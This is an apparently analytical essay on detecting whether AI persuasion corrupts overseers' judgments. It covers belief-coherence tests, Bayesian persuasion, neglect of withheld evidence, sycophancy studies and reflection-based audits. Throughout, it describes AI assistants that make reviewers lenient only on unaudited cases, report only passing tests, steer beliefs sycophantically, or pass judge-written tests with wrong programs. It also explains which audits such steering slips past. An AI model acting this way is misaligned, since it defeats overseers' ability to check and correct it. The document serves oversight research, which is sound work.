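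Training can widen the gap between reviewers' accuracy on checkable cases and their accuracy on the rest. Suppose a developer tests its reviewers every month on checkable cases, replaces those whose accuracy slips, and trains an assistant on the reviewers' approval. One version of the assistant makes reviewers more lenient about everything, and another makes them more lenient only where nobody can check. The developer replaces the reviewers influenced by the first version, so their generous approvals stop counting in its favour. The reviewers influenced by the second version pass the test and keep approving its answers, so training gradually favours it. This can happen even if the assistant has no plan and doesn't know about the test.

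This is an argument, and it has not yet been observed in overseers. The programming experiment shows something like it on a small scale, though the reservations about that training apply here too. Training rewarded passing the two simplest tests, and the trained model wrote wrong programs that passed the simple tests judges wrote themselves. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote.

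A developer can weaken the effect by keeping the audited cases secret and indistinguishable from the rest, so that influence can't easily differ between audited and unaudited cases. Basing no training decisions on who passed the audit helps even more, but then the developer has to keep using approvals from reviewers it knows are failing. Random resource-intensive checks ease this conflict somewhat, because any case may be audited.

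An overseer's judgment can also be corrupted without manipulation, if they lose skill and become less accurate. Lenharo describes a study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. An overseer who lets an assistant do the checking for a year may lose skill in the same way, even if the assistant is always right.

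The pattern of errors can help identify the cause. Disuse should lower d' on similar cases whether or not the overseer discussed them with the AI, and the new errors should go in both directions. Persuasion should shift errors toward the AI's position, mostly on the cases it argued about. The panel's accuracy held up on undiscussed cases, which is evidence against a general loss of skill. The remedy also depends on the cause, because regular work without the AI may restore a faded skill but won't by itself correct a mistaken belief.

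## Tests of whether belief changes are coherent

Researchers can check whether an overseer's successive judgments are coherent even on questions that nobody can settle. Suppose a reviewer gives a program a 60% chance of being safe, but fully expects to give it 80% after tomorrow's conversation with an AI. If the reviewer already expects the evidence to justify 80%, they should say 80% now. People who use everything they know can expect to change their minds, but not in a particular direction on average.

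In symbols, if p is someone's probability now and p′ is their probability after the next piece of evidence, then

E[p′] = p

where E is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by how likely the person thinks it is. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. It follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Say the reviewer is about to run a test that 90% of safe programs pass and 40% of unsafe ones pass. At 60%, they should expect a pass 70% of the time. A pass would raise their probability to about 77%, and a failure would lower it to 20%. The average of the two, weighted 70 to 30, is 60% again.

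If an overseer's probabilities keep moving in a predictable direction, something other than evidence may be moving them. Checking for this requires a record of the probabilities but not the right answers, though it assumes that overseers ought to be coherent in this sense.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, built a test on the idea that people should change their minds only as much as they learn. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2 and zero when the person is sure.

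Their example is someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and keeps track of the probability that both will be heads.

| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 → 1/2 → 1 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 → 1/2 → 0 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 → 0 → 0 | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4 → 0 → 0 | 1/16 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. Uncertainty starts at 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 and ends at zero, so it also falls by 3/16. Movement and the reduction in uncertainty differ for any single pair of tosses but match on average.

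The averages match for any kind of evidence. For a single change from p to p′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

Just before the change, p is fixed, and by the martingale property the average of p − p′ is zero. The right-hand side therefore averages zero at every step, and so does its sum over any number of steps.

Too much movement means that a person keeps changing their mind without becoming any surer, perhaps because they overreact to each new argument or forget earlier ones. Too little means that they become sure without having wavered much, which can be a sign of confirmation bias. A single person's record can raise suspicion. Someone who starts at 1/2 and eventually learns the answer should average 1/4 in movement, so their total should exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. Eight swings between 10% and 90% would exceed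 that limit. Augenblick and Rabin used a tighter proof to lower it to about 2.07, which four such swings exceed.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People with a lot of excess movement in the first half of a year tended to have it in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who made an above-average number of forecasts. Careless reporting could create excess movement, but to explain this result the errors would have needed a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for beliefs near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin thought implausible.

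The forecasts were made years before today's chatbots, so 20% excess movement in an overseer may be normal. Researchers would need to compare it with the excess of an unexposed overseer, or with the same overseer's excess before exposure.

### Predicting the change from the starting point

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test the property another way, by asking whether someone's present belief predicts which way it will move. They fit a straight line through many cases:

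change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for a coherent reasoner. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% would on average gain six percentage points more than one that starts at 20%.

They tested six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasting real events, responding to contentious opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue with them, and deciding from abstracts and reviews whether a conference should accept a paper. At each step of a model's reasoning, a separate model read the text and estimated how strongly the first model believed its answer. When models reasoned by themselves, the score was positive in 51 of the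 54 combinations of model, instructions and question type.

| Kind of question | Average Martingale Score, reasoning alone |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 |
| Paper review | 0.086 |
| Contentious opinions | 0.103 |

These scores measure one step of reasoning, and the effect may build up over many steps. Telling the models to think critically and challenge their own first opinions barely helped overall, lowering the average score from 0.075 to 0.072. Entrenchment was worst on the contentious opinions, where an answer key is hardest to find.

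On forecasting questions, He and colleagues could compare the Martingale Score with accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. Setups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, while those with a score around 0.04 did worse. The study did not establish a link with accuracy for paper review, perhaps because conference decisions are unreliable, and it had no way to check the accuracy of opinions. The evidence that entrenchment goes with worse judgment therefore comes from forecasting, where entrenchment was mildest.

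A positive slope can also arise when a model's initial beliefs are underconfident. Suppose it first gives 60% to statements that are true 80% of the time and 40% to statements that are true 20% of the time. If careful thought moves these beliefs to 80% and 20%, the model has learned something about both kinds of statement, but the slope is well above zero because its high beliefs rose and its low beliefs fell. The link with accuracy makes this an unlikely explanation of the forecasting results, but nothing rules it out for the opinions.

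### Noise in the record

People who report a probability of 70% today might say 65% tomorrow without having learned anything. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out how such noise distorts both tests. If a reported belief happens to be too high, the next report will probably be lower, so high beliefs seem to fall and low ones seem to rise. For a perfectly rational person whose reports contain random errors with variance σ², the slope is not zero but

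−σ² ÷ (variance of true beliefs + σ²)

and the excess movement grows by 2σ² at every step. If an overseer's true beliefs vary across cases with a standard deviation of 20 points and the reporting errors have one of 10 points, the slope comes out at −0.2. That is larger than nearly all the scores He and colleagues found, and it would make an overseer who never changed their mind appear to overreact.

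Random errors of this kind push the slope down, so they can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and may have hidden some of the entrenchment. They are a serious problem for an audit that looks for overreaction. Akke and colleagues correct the slope by using the belief recorded one step earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the two later reports. In their simulation of a rational agent with noisy reports, the correction moved the slope from −0.035 to 0.002. Auditors could get the extra report this correction needs by having a panel judge its frozen cases twice before the exposure begins.

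With the correction in place, Akke and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on choosing chemistry and biology experiments. The models overreacted to new results at every stage. The earlier study by He and colleagues mostly involved models reasoning without new data. An AI overseer may therefore hold too firmly to its first judgment when it reasons alone but overreact to new material from an AI debater, so developers could not infer its behavior in one situation from tests in the other.

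### A steady push toward approval

Neither test can detect an AI that persuades an overseer to move from 50% to 75% on every case. The movement is (1/4)², or 1/16, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 1/4 to 3/16. Augenblick and Rabin mention this case. When the starting belief p is 1/2, the factor 2p − 1 in their formula is zero, so the result is zero wherever the belief goes next. The Martingale Score similarly misses an AI that adds ten percentage points to every probability, because the slope stays at zero and the whole rise goes into β₀, which is not part of the score.

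An AI that always argues for approval would produce a steady push toward approval, which calls for a more direct test. If overseers know in advance that the AI will argue for approval on every case, only the quality of its arguments can be evidence. The average probability they assign to approval being right should therefore be the same after the discussions as before.

For example, suppose the AI can find a strong argument for 80% of good programs and 30% of bad ones, and the overseer initially thinks a program has a 40% chance of being good. A strong argument should raise that probability to 64%. A weak one should lower it to 16%, because the AI would probably have found a better argument for a good program. Given the overseer's initial beliefs, strong and weak arguments are equally likely, so the updated probabilities should average 40%. An overseer who goes up to 64% after strong arguments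 but stays at 40% after weak ones will average 52%, and an auditor can measure that 12-point rise without knowing which programs were good.

Auditors should run both the movement test and the test of average change, since they detect different faults. Augenblick and Rabin simulated sets of 100 belief sequences, some from people who overreacted to evidence and some from people who reasoned perfectly but started at 60% when the right starting point was 50%. The movement test detected the overreaction in 62% of the sets and the wrong start in 6%, which is about its false-alarm rate. The test of average change detected the wrong start in 52% of the sets and the overreaction in 3%.

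A rise in the average can therefore come from correct reasoning, because the martingale property concerns what people expect given their own beliefs, and those beliefs may be wrong. If 70% of the programs in the example are good, rather than the 40% the overseer assumes, strong arguments will arrive 65% of the time and the overseer's average will rise from 40% to about 47%. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, proved a general version of this result. Roughly, when two people start from different probabilities, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. So an auditor who thinks most of the programs are good will expect the overseer to drift toward approval and call it learning, while an auditor who agrees with the overseer's 40% will be alarmed by the same drift.

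Tracking the overseer over many discussions should help separate the two explanations. An overseer who began with too low an estimate will notice that strong arguments keep arriving and will start new cases at a higher probability, so the rise during each discussion should shrink. If the overseer still starts new cases at 40% and finishes at 52% after several hundred discussions, a wrong starting point is a poor explanation for the rise.

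The average can also stay the same because opposite shifts cancel out. In the first conspiracy-theory experiment by Costello's team, the AI raised belief in one group about as much as it lowered it in the other, so the average across both groups hardly changed. The test therefore has to be run separately for the cases where the AI argued each side, or alongside the assigned-side error bound, which uses the gap between the groups.

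### The prosecutor and the rational judge

The panel in the invented example approved 40% of the discussed cases before its conversations with the AI and 58% afterwards. That rise alone does not mean the panel fails the direct test, because the martingale property applies to probabilities, not verdicts. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example of the difference.

A judge thinks that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone whose probability of guilt is at least 50%. With no further evidence, the judge acquits everybody. A prosecutor who wants convictions chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to question, and must report the full result honestly. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones.

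Out of 100 defendants, the investigation points to guilt for all 30 of the guilty and for 30 of the 70 innocent. A defendant in that group of 60 has a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts all of them. The judge is sure that the other 40 are innocent and acquits them. The average probability of guilt is still 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. The conviction rate has risen from 0% to 60%, even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor did and why.

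The judge's accuracy doesn't change either. Acquitting everybody was right for 70 defendants, and after the investigation the judge is right about 40 acquittals and 30 convictions. But the 30 mistakes used to be guilty people going free and are now innocent people going to prison. An auditor would notice this only by counting the two kinds of mistake separately, as signal detection theory does. With a thorough investigation, the judge would have got all 100 verdicts right, so the prosecutor's choice of evidence left the judge making 30 avoidable mistakes.

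An AI assistant that decides which tests to run on a program is in a similar position to the prosecutor. Suppose the panel gave each of the 120 discussed cases it first rejected a 30% chance of being good, and that it approves a case when that chance reaches 50%. An AI that chose its tests as skilfully as the prosecutor could get a perfectly rational panel to approve 72 of them. The panel in the example changed its verdict on 48, so the shift doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly, and audits need to record probabilities as well as verdicts. Even if the panel's average probability stays the same, the AI may have chosen the evidence to steer the panel toward particular verdicts.

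In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor can't hide the result of an investigation. An AI that ran twenty tests and mentioned only the ones that passed would break that rule. A rational overseer who knew the AI did this would adjust for the unreported tests, but people often don't.

### Overlooking the evidence that is missing

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people correct for withheld evidence when they know the rule for withholding it. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number that agreed with their guess, adding contrary ones only if needed to reach three. Participants had to answer questions about these rules correctly before starting.

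Suppose someone sees 130, guesses "above", and then sees 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. But two numbers are missing, and the computer would have shown them if they were above 100, so each must be 50, 70 or 90, averaging 70. The right estimate is (130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70)/6, or 110.

Many participants ignored the missing numbers. Their estimates were too high after a high first number and too low after a low one, compared with a control group that received the same information with every number on the screen. For about 60% of participants, the most typical response was either exactly rational or a plain average of the visible numbers, so the bias came more from some people ignoring the missing numbers entirely than from everyone making a small mistake. When Enke made the arithmetic harder without making the missing numbers harder to infer, more people forgot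 about them. An on-screen reminder to think about the missing numbers cut the neglect by about half.

Judging a long technical case for approval is much harder than averaging six numbers, so overseers may neglect missing evidence more than Enke's participants did, though those participants were not judging arguments. If an AI always argues for approval, the beliefs of an overseer who neglects missing evidence will drift upward, and the direct test should detect the drift. If the AI supports whichever side the overseer already leans toward, as Enke's computer did, high beliefs rise and low ones fall. The average may not move, but the Martingale Score should be positive. The reminder also suggests the simple precaution of asking overseers to write down what a critic of the AI's case would have shown them.

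### An assistant that agrees

The belief changes that some agreeable assistants cause can pass all of these tests. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a person who tells a chatbot a hypothesis, chosen with a probability equal to how strongly they believe it. The chatbot replies with an example typical of that hypothesis, and the person mistakes it for independent evidence. Averaged over the hypotheses the person might have stated, each example appears exactly as often as the person expected, so the average belief does not change and, on average, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty. Each person nevertheless grows more and more certain of some hypothesis, and which one does not depend on the truth.

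Batista and Griffiths then ran an experiment with 557 people, who saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people suspect something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, GPT-5.1 showed them further examples. The rule was found by 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers, compared with 5.9% of those who saw the chatbot's ordinary behaviour. That ordinary behaviour raised people's confidence about as much as a version told to be sycophantic. More people dropped out of the random group, where about 16% never gave a final confidence rating, but counting that many as failures would still leave a success rate of about a quarter.

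A chatbot that says only true things can still lead a perfectly rational user to a false belief. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated such a user talking with a chatbot for 100 rounds about a yes-or-no question. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot, which has two relevant facts, mentions one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random and almost never leads the user to 99% confidence in the wrong answer. A chatbot that picks whichever true fact best supports the user's stated opinion does so more often than an impartial one, but less often than one that can make things up.

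Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic reduced these failures but did not end them, and Chandra and colleagues compare this result with Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge. Coherence still limits the harm. If warned users correctly estimate how common each kind of chatbot is, at most 1% of those who reach 99% confidence can be wrong. This limit does not hold for users who trust the chatbot more than they should.

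In checkable cases, auditors can avoid this problem by adding the right answer to the end of each record as a final belief of 0 or 1, as Augenblick and Rabin did with the forecasters. If an agreeable assistant has made an overseer 99% sure of something false, the record then ends with a 99-point change and almost no remaining uncertainty to account for it. Without a known answer to add, the overseer's record can look exactly like that of someone who learned the truth.

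## Whether independent reflection reaches the same verdict

An overseer's beliefs can change coherently and still lead to a mistaken verdict, so it helps to check whether anyone reaches the same verdict without the AI. Suppose a reviewer approves a program after talking to an AI. If other careful reviewers approve it after studying the code for an afternoon without the AI, the code probably supports the verdict. If none of them do, something in the conversation must explain the change.

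### Four ways to run the test

The easiest check is to return the case to the same overseer some weeks later, without the AI, and compare the new verdict with those from before and just after the discussion. The overseer has already heard the AI's arguments, so their reflection isn't independent of it. They may also repeat their last verdict because they remember it and want to stand by it. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) mentions the "trivial stability lent by memory" to repeated answers, which the wish to seem consistent strengthens.

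A verdict that flips back doesn't prove much either, because people change their answers for little reason. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans rated a policy on a seven-point scale, spent seven minutes on a task, and rated it again. Of those who watched an unrelated video, 17.4% changed their rating and 6.4% moved between supporting, opposing and neutral. Of those who wrote down their own reflections, 23.0% changed their rating and 7.4% moved between positions. Of those who used a chatbot that asked neutral questions and was instructed not to push a view, 30.1% changed their rating and 13.8% moved between positions. A study that counts reversals after reflection therefore needs a comparison group that doesn't reflect, to measure how many reversals happen anyway.

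Auditors can instead give the case to unexposed overseers and compare their verdict with the exposed overseer's new one. But people differ in skill, strictness and values. A stricter reviewer may reject the program because of different standards, and would have rejected it a year earlier too. Auditors can reduce this problem by using only unexposed overseers whose first verdict matched the exposed overseer's, and then counting how many change their minds.

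If the overseer is an AI, developers can restore a snapshot from before the exposure and have it reason about the case many times, since its answers vary from run to run. If the snapshot approves the program in 20 of 100 runs when it answers quickly and in 70 of 100 when it reasons at length, its own reasoning supports the change to approval. But if the snapshot and the AI that argued with the overseer were trained on much the same text, they may share a mistake, and extra runs will only repeat it. The snapshot may also fail to reproduce a good change, since He et al. found that models reasoning alone tend to become more confident in their first view.

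The last method is to correct the exposed overseers. Auditors tell them which of the AI's claims were false and what it left out, then ask for another verdict. If the change disappears, it probably rested on those claims. But a correction is another attempt to persuade, and in the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello's team, correction pushed belief below where it had started. An overseer who accepts the correction may not be thinking any more carefully than before. Others may keep their last answer out of pride, or because they have forgotten the false claim but kept the impression it left.

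### The panel's 60 changed verdicts

The panel in the invented example changed its verdict on 60 of the 200 cases it discussed with the AI. Suppose a second panel, which never talked to the AI, starts with the first panel's original verdicts on those 60 cases. It reflects on them without help and reaches the first panel's new verdict on 18. It then reads the AI's arguments, which someone has fact-checked and rewritten in plain language, and reaches the new verdict on 33, including the original 18. It never reaches the new verdict on the other 27.

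| Changed verdicts | How the second panel reached them | If the first panel was learning | If it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | By reflecting alone | A careful reader would have got there anyway | Both panels wavered on borderline cases, or share a mistake |
| 15 | After reading the AI's checked arguments | The AI supplied a good reason that is hard to find alone | True but one-sided facts persuaded both panels |
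| 27 | Never | The second panel didn't follow a good argument | False claims, tone or fatigue moved the first panel, or its verdicts were simply inconsistent |

The second panel reached 18 of the 60 new verdicts, or 30%. On the cases it never discussed with the AI, the first panel changed 16% of its verdicts. If the second panel changed its mind at that rate, it would reach about 10 of the new verdicts, and 18 or more only about once in 200 tries. So the second panel seems to have found reasons for the new verdicts by reflecting on these cases.

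However, the first panel changed its mind about all of these cases, so many are probably close calls, on which people reverse themselves more often. If people usually reverse themselves on 30% of close calls, the second panel would reach 18 of the new verdicts through ordinary inconsistency alone.

The 32 undiscussed cases on which the first panel also changed its mind are a better comparison, because no AI argued about them. If the second panel reproduces about 10 of those 32 changes, also roughly 30%, then the changes that followed a discussion with the AI are no harder to reproduce than the panel's ordinary ones. If it reproduces 20, the changes that followed a discussion are much harder to reproduce, and the discussions look more suspicious.

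This comparison also affects how we should read the 27 changes that were never reproduced. Without the discussions, the panel would probably have changed about 32 of its 200 verdicts on the discussed cases, as it did on the others. If a second panel can reproduce only 10 of every 32 such changes, up to 22 of the 27 could be ordinary inconsistency. The figures don't show that the 27 are the changes the discussions added, even though the discussions seem to have added a similar number, 28 (60 − 32).

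The AI always argued for approval, but 12 of the 60 changed verdicts went from approve to reject. Persuasion by the AI is a poor explanation for the 27 changes if they include most of those 12, and a better one if all 27 went toward approval.

### Conclusions that few people reach alone

The main objection to the test is that people learn many things they could never have worked out alone. A mathematician who reads a proof changes their mind for a good reason, even though a hundred colleagues thinking alone for a month might not find that proof. Go players adopted strategies that generations of professionals had missed after seeing programs use them.

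The same thing happens with a short puzzle. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, told people that Paul is looking at Linda, Linda is looking at John, Paul is married and John is not, then asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at John, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that nobody can tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

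The researchers gave this puzzle and another to 12 groups of students, averaging 19 people each. In groups that discussed the puzzles, the right answer usually spread, even from two people in a group of 14. In groups whose members could see each other's answers but not talk, right answers became more common no faster than when the students had worked alone. One discussion group started with nobody who had the right answer and never found it. An auditor who used that group as the unexposed panel would have wrongly concluded that the right answer was suspicious.

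Reflection alone therefore gives much stronger evidence for a change than against it. Suppose, in another invented example, that an unexposed panel reflecting alone reproduces 40% of the changes that come from learning and 10% of those that come from corruption. Reproducing a change then favours learning by 4 to 1, while failing to reproduce it favours corruption by only 90 to 60, or 1.5 to 1.

Giving the panel the AI's arguments makes a failure to reproduce a change more informative, because good arguments should persuade careful people. But it also repeats the exposure, so the panel may fall for the same bad arguments. Suppose a panel that has read the arguments reproduces 80% of the learned changes and 30% of the corrupted ones. Failure then favours corruption by 70 to 20, or 3.5 to 1, but success favours learning by only 80 to 30, or about 2.7 to 1. This is a reason to run the panel both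 with and without the arguments, as in the example, and to treat the 18 changes as better supported than the 15.

Rewriting the arguments in plain language removes fluency and flattery, and checking the facts removes false claims, but neither removes a misleading selection of true facts.

### Checking one step at a time

One proposed repair is to split the argument into steps and give each step to a different person, who doesn't know the conclusion or which side the argument supports. Nobody then reads enough of the argument to be persuaded by the whole. The marriage puzzle is easy to split among three checkers, who don't need to have heard it. One confirms that if Linda is married, a married person is looking at John. Another confirms that if she is unmarried, a married person is looking at her. The third confirms that she must be one or the other.

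Checkers make mistakes, and longer arguments give them more chances to do so. If each checker wrongly rejects a sound step 2% of the time, a sound argument of 20 steps passes only about 67% of the time. With three checkers per step and a majority vote, it passes about 98% of the time, provided that the checkers' mistakes are unrelated. Voting would not correct a mistake that they all share, such as a common misunderstanding of a programming language.

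Checking every step is enough to verify a proof, but not most arguments for approving a program. Suppose the AI argues that automated tests cover the changed code, that the code passed them all, and that changes that pass such tests rarely cause trouble. Each step could be true even if the tests never look for security flaws, and security is what matters for this program. A reviewer who sees only one step can't notice the omission. Someone has to look for what is missing from the whole argument, which exposes that person to it again. Christiano's plan to show overseers only small pieces of a task has the same limitation.

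### Whether people can justify the new answer

An overseer's own explanation can help distinguish understanding from copying. In another experiment, Claidière and colleagues gave the marriage puzzle to 295 people online, and about 80% got it wrong at first. Each participant then read an earlier participant's argument for the right answer, gave a final answer and wrote an argument for it.

| Argument they read | Switched to the right answer | Switchers who wrote a complete justification |
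|---|---|---|
| Complete | 49.6% | 39 of 59 |
| Incomplete | 22.2% | 18 of 26 |

About a third of the people who switched to the right answer couldn't fully justify it. An auditor who looked only at the answers would have thought everyone who switched understood the puzzle. The people who read an incomplete argument and then wrote a complete one must have worked out the missing part themselves, which is good evidence of learning. However, fewer people switched after reading an incomplete argument, and those who did may already have been better at puzzles.

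In a related experiment, the researchers passed arguments along chains of eight people or groups, each persuaded by someone before them. The arguments were as convincing at the end as at the beginning. Participants often rewrote them in their own words, sometimes in more detail than the version they had read, which suggests they were rebuilding the arguments from what they understood. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, likewise found that many people who read an argument against their own answer switched to the correct one.

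Half of the people who read a complete and correct argument kept their wrong answer. If the second panel in the example is no better at following arguments, some of the 27 changes it didn't reproduce could be genuine learning. Auditors could check this by asking members of the second panel to explain the argument they rejected, since someone who can't explain an argument hasn't tested it.

Asking for a justification works well here because anyone can verify the puzzle's answer. On a question such as how much risk to accept, someone an AI has misled can often give a fluent and complete account of the AI's reasons. That account would show that they remember the argument, and perhaps understand it, but not that the argument is good.

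### Information or group pressure

Panels usually reflect by talking, and people may change their minds to fit in with the group. Political scientists have studied this with deliberative polls, which James Fishkin developed. A random sample of people answer questions about a policy, read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question experts from different sides, and then answer the same questions again.

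Luskin and colleagues analysed the first of these polls, in which 301 British people spent a weekend in Manchester in April 1994 discussing crime. On the typical question, just over half of them changed their position. Their score on four factual questions about the legal system rose from 53% to 71%. On four of the five groups of policy questions, people who answered all the factual questions correctly at the end had moved further in the direction of the group's overall shift than people who got none right, by 7% to 10% of the scale.

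The group had a smaller effect. Being in the group with the highest initial average on an issue, rather than the lowest, would have moved a participant by about 4% of the scale. If people had simply been conforming, members of each group should also have ended up closer together, but this happened in only 53 of the 100 combinations of group and issue.

This is modest evidence that information mattered more than pressure. The poll had no control group, and the researchers used what people knew at the end as a stand-in for what they had learned. People who pay close attention may both know more facts and change their minds more, without the facts causing the change.

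Later polls have included control groups, who answered the questions twice without deliberating. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two such polls, covering 32 countries and nearly 8,000 people. Opinions in the control groups consistently moved closer together, so being asked twice was enough to produce some apparent agreement. An auditor therefore can't assume that reflection caused a panel to converge after a second look.

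Goyal and colleagues also measured whether people changed places relative to each other. For every pair of participants, they checked whether the one who supported a proposal more strongly at first still did so afterwards. Leaving ties aside, the measure is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

If everyone becomes more lenient by the same amount, or moves the same fraction of the way toward the average, τ stays at 1. The people who deliberated had a lower τ than the control group on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other, so they had not just drifted together. This counts against simple conformity. But τ also falls when people answer carelessly, so the comparison with the control group is essential.

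In a third poll, the researchers linked transcripts of 116 group discussions to the changes in opinion. Groups moved further toward a position when members voiced more support for it, and this link was stronger when speakers gave reasons and examples. Adding new information made no comparable difference. The study was observational, so something else may have caused both the talk and the change. If the pattern is causal, it is only partly reassuring for overseers of AI, because a language model can give any number of reasons and examples for a false conclusion.

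Two recent experiments compare the influence of AI with that of deliberation. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with one of six language models, then compared the average change of opinion on each proposal with the change in earlier deliberative polls on it. The changes tended to go in the same direction. There was no such match among people who talked to the AI about travel instead.

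This is the reflection test applied to averages, and the models did fairly well on it. But the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the conversations with AI left it unchanged. The averages can therefore match even if different people change their minds, or do so for different reasons. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI could inform people better than a poll, in which case a mismatch would count in the AI's favour.

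Format may explain part of the difference. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI that drafts statements for a group to agree on, and reports that groups were less divided after using it. That agreement could come from good reasons or from everyone reading the same AI-written text.

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants then discussed the policy in groups of three. By the end, those who had reflected with the chatbot had moved 0.73 points from their first rating, compared with 0.76 for those who had reflected alone and 0.79 for those who had watched the video. The average direction of change didn't differ either. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot did not steer people. An auditor would hope for this result, since people reached similar positions with and without the AI. However, the group discussion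 came last and may have hidden differences that the chatbot had caused.

Changes of opinion can also last for reasons other than the arguments. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects* reports that more than 500 American voters who had deliberated for a weekend voted differently from a control group about a year later. It attributes the difference to greater political engagement. A verdict that lasts a year doesn't show that the overseer still has the reasons for it.

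### Asking the overseer

Asking the overseer whether she endorses the change is much easier, but she would answer using the judgment that the exposure may have altered. If an AI has persuaded her that tested code needs no further review, she will see that she used to reject tested code and sincerely say that she has improved. An overseer who has learned something true will say the same. A "no" is more useful, because someone who rejects her new verdict has usually noticed something wrong with how she reached it.

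People's sense of having learned is also a poor measure of what they know. In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 402 people to discuss immigration in online groups, to work through the same material alone, or just to have access to it. Participants then rated whether they had learned something, become less confused or changed their views. Compared with access alone, group discussion raised these ratings by 9 percentage points and working alone raised them by 5. On a factual quiz, the gains were 4 points for the groups and 7 for those working alone, a difference that chance could explain.

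People's opinions of an AI are no better a guide, because they may trust it more even after it misleads them. Hewitt and colleagues found that participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling or enjoyable than most other models, but the models had nearly the same effects on their beliefs.

Auditors might do better to ask the overseer, before she is exposed to the AI, what would change her mind. She could write down that she would approve tested code more often if there were evidence that the tests had caught most of last year's security flaws. If she later approves it more often without such evidence, she has departed from her own standard. But she may also have learned that the standard was wrong, which she could not have anticipated when she wrote it.

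### Where reflection starts and in what order it goes

All of these tests assume that reflection leads to one conclusion. Some philosophers make a similar assumption when they say that a person should value whatever they would value after ideal reflection, with full information and no bias. But a person can reflect in many ways, and the order in which they meet ideas may decide what they conclude. Asking the person which way is best does not solve the problem, because the answer may also depend on what they have already read.

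For example, suppose an overseer thinks a program is as likely to be safe as not, so her odds are 1 to 1. She will read two equally strong arguments, one that it is safe and one that it isn't. At full weight, each would change her odds by a factor of 4, but she gives less weight to an argument against what she currently believes, so it changes them by a factor of only 2.

| Order | After the first argument | After the second argument | Final probability that it is safe |
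|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, then unsafe | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Unsafe, then safe | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

She would approve the program after reading the two arguments in one order and reject it after reading them in the other. A perfectly rational overseer would finish at odds of 1 to 1 in both cases. Her starting point matters for the same reason. If she had initially favored approval, she would have discounted the argument against it even if she had read that argument first.

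The way people reflect can also affect the result. In Li and colleagues' experiment, before either group had talked to anyone, people who wrote down their reflections alone held slightly more extreme positions than people who had watched the video. A panel that reflects in silence might therefore harden its first verdicts, which would lead an auditor to count fewer of the AI's changes as reproduced.

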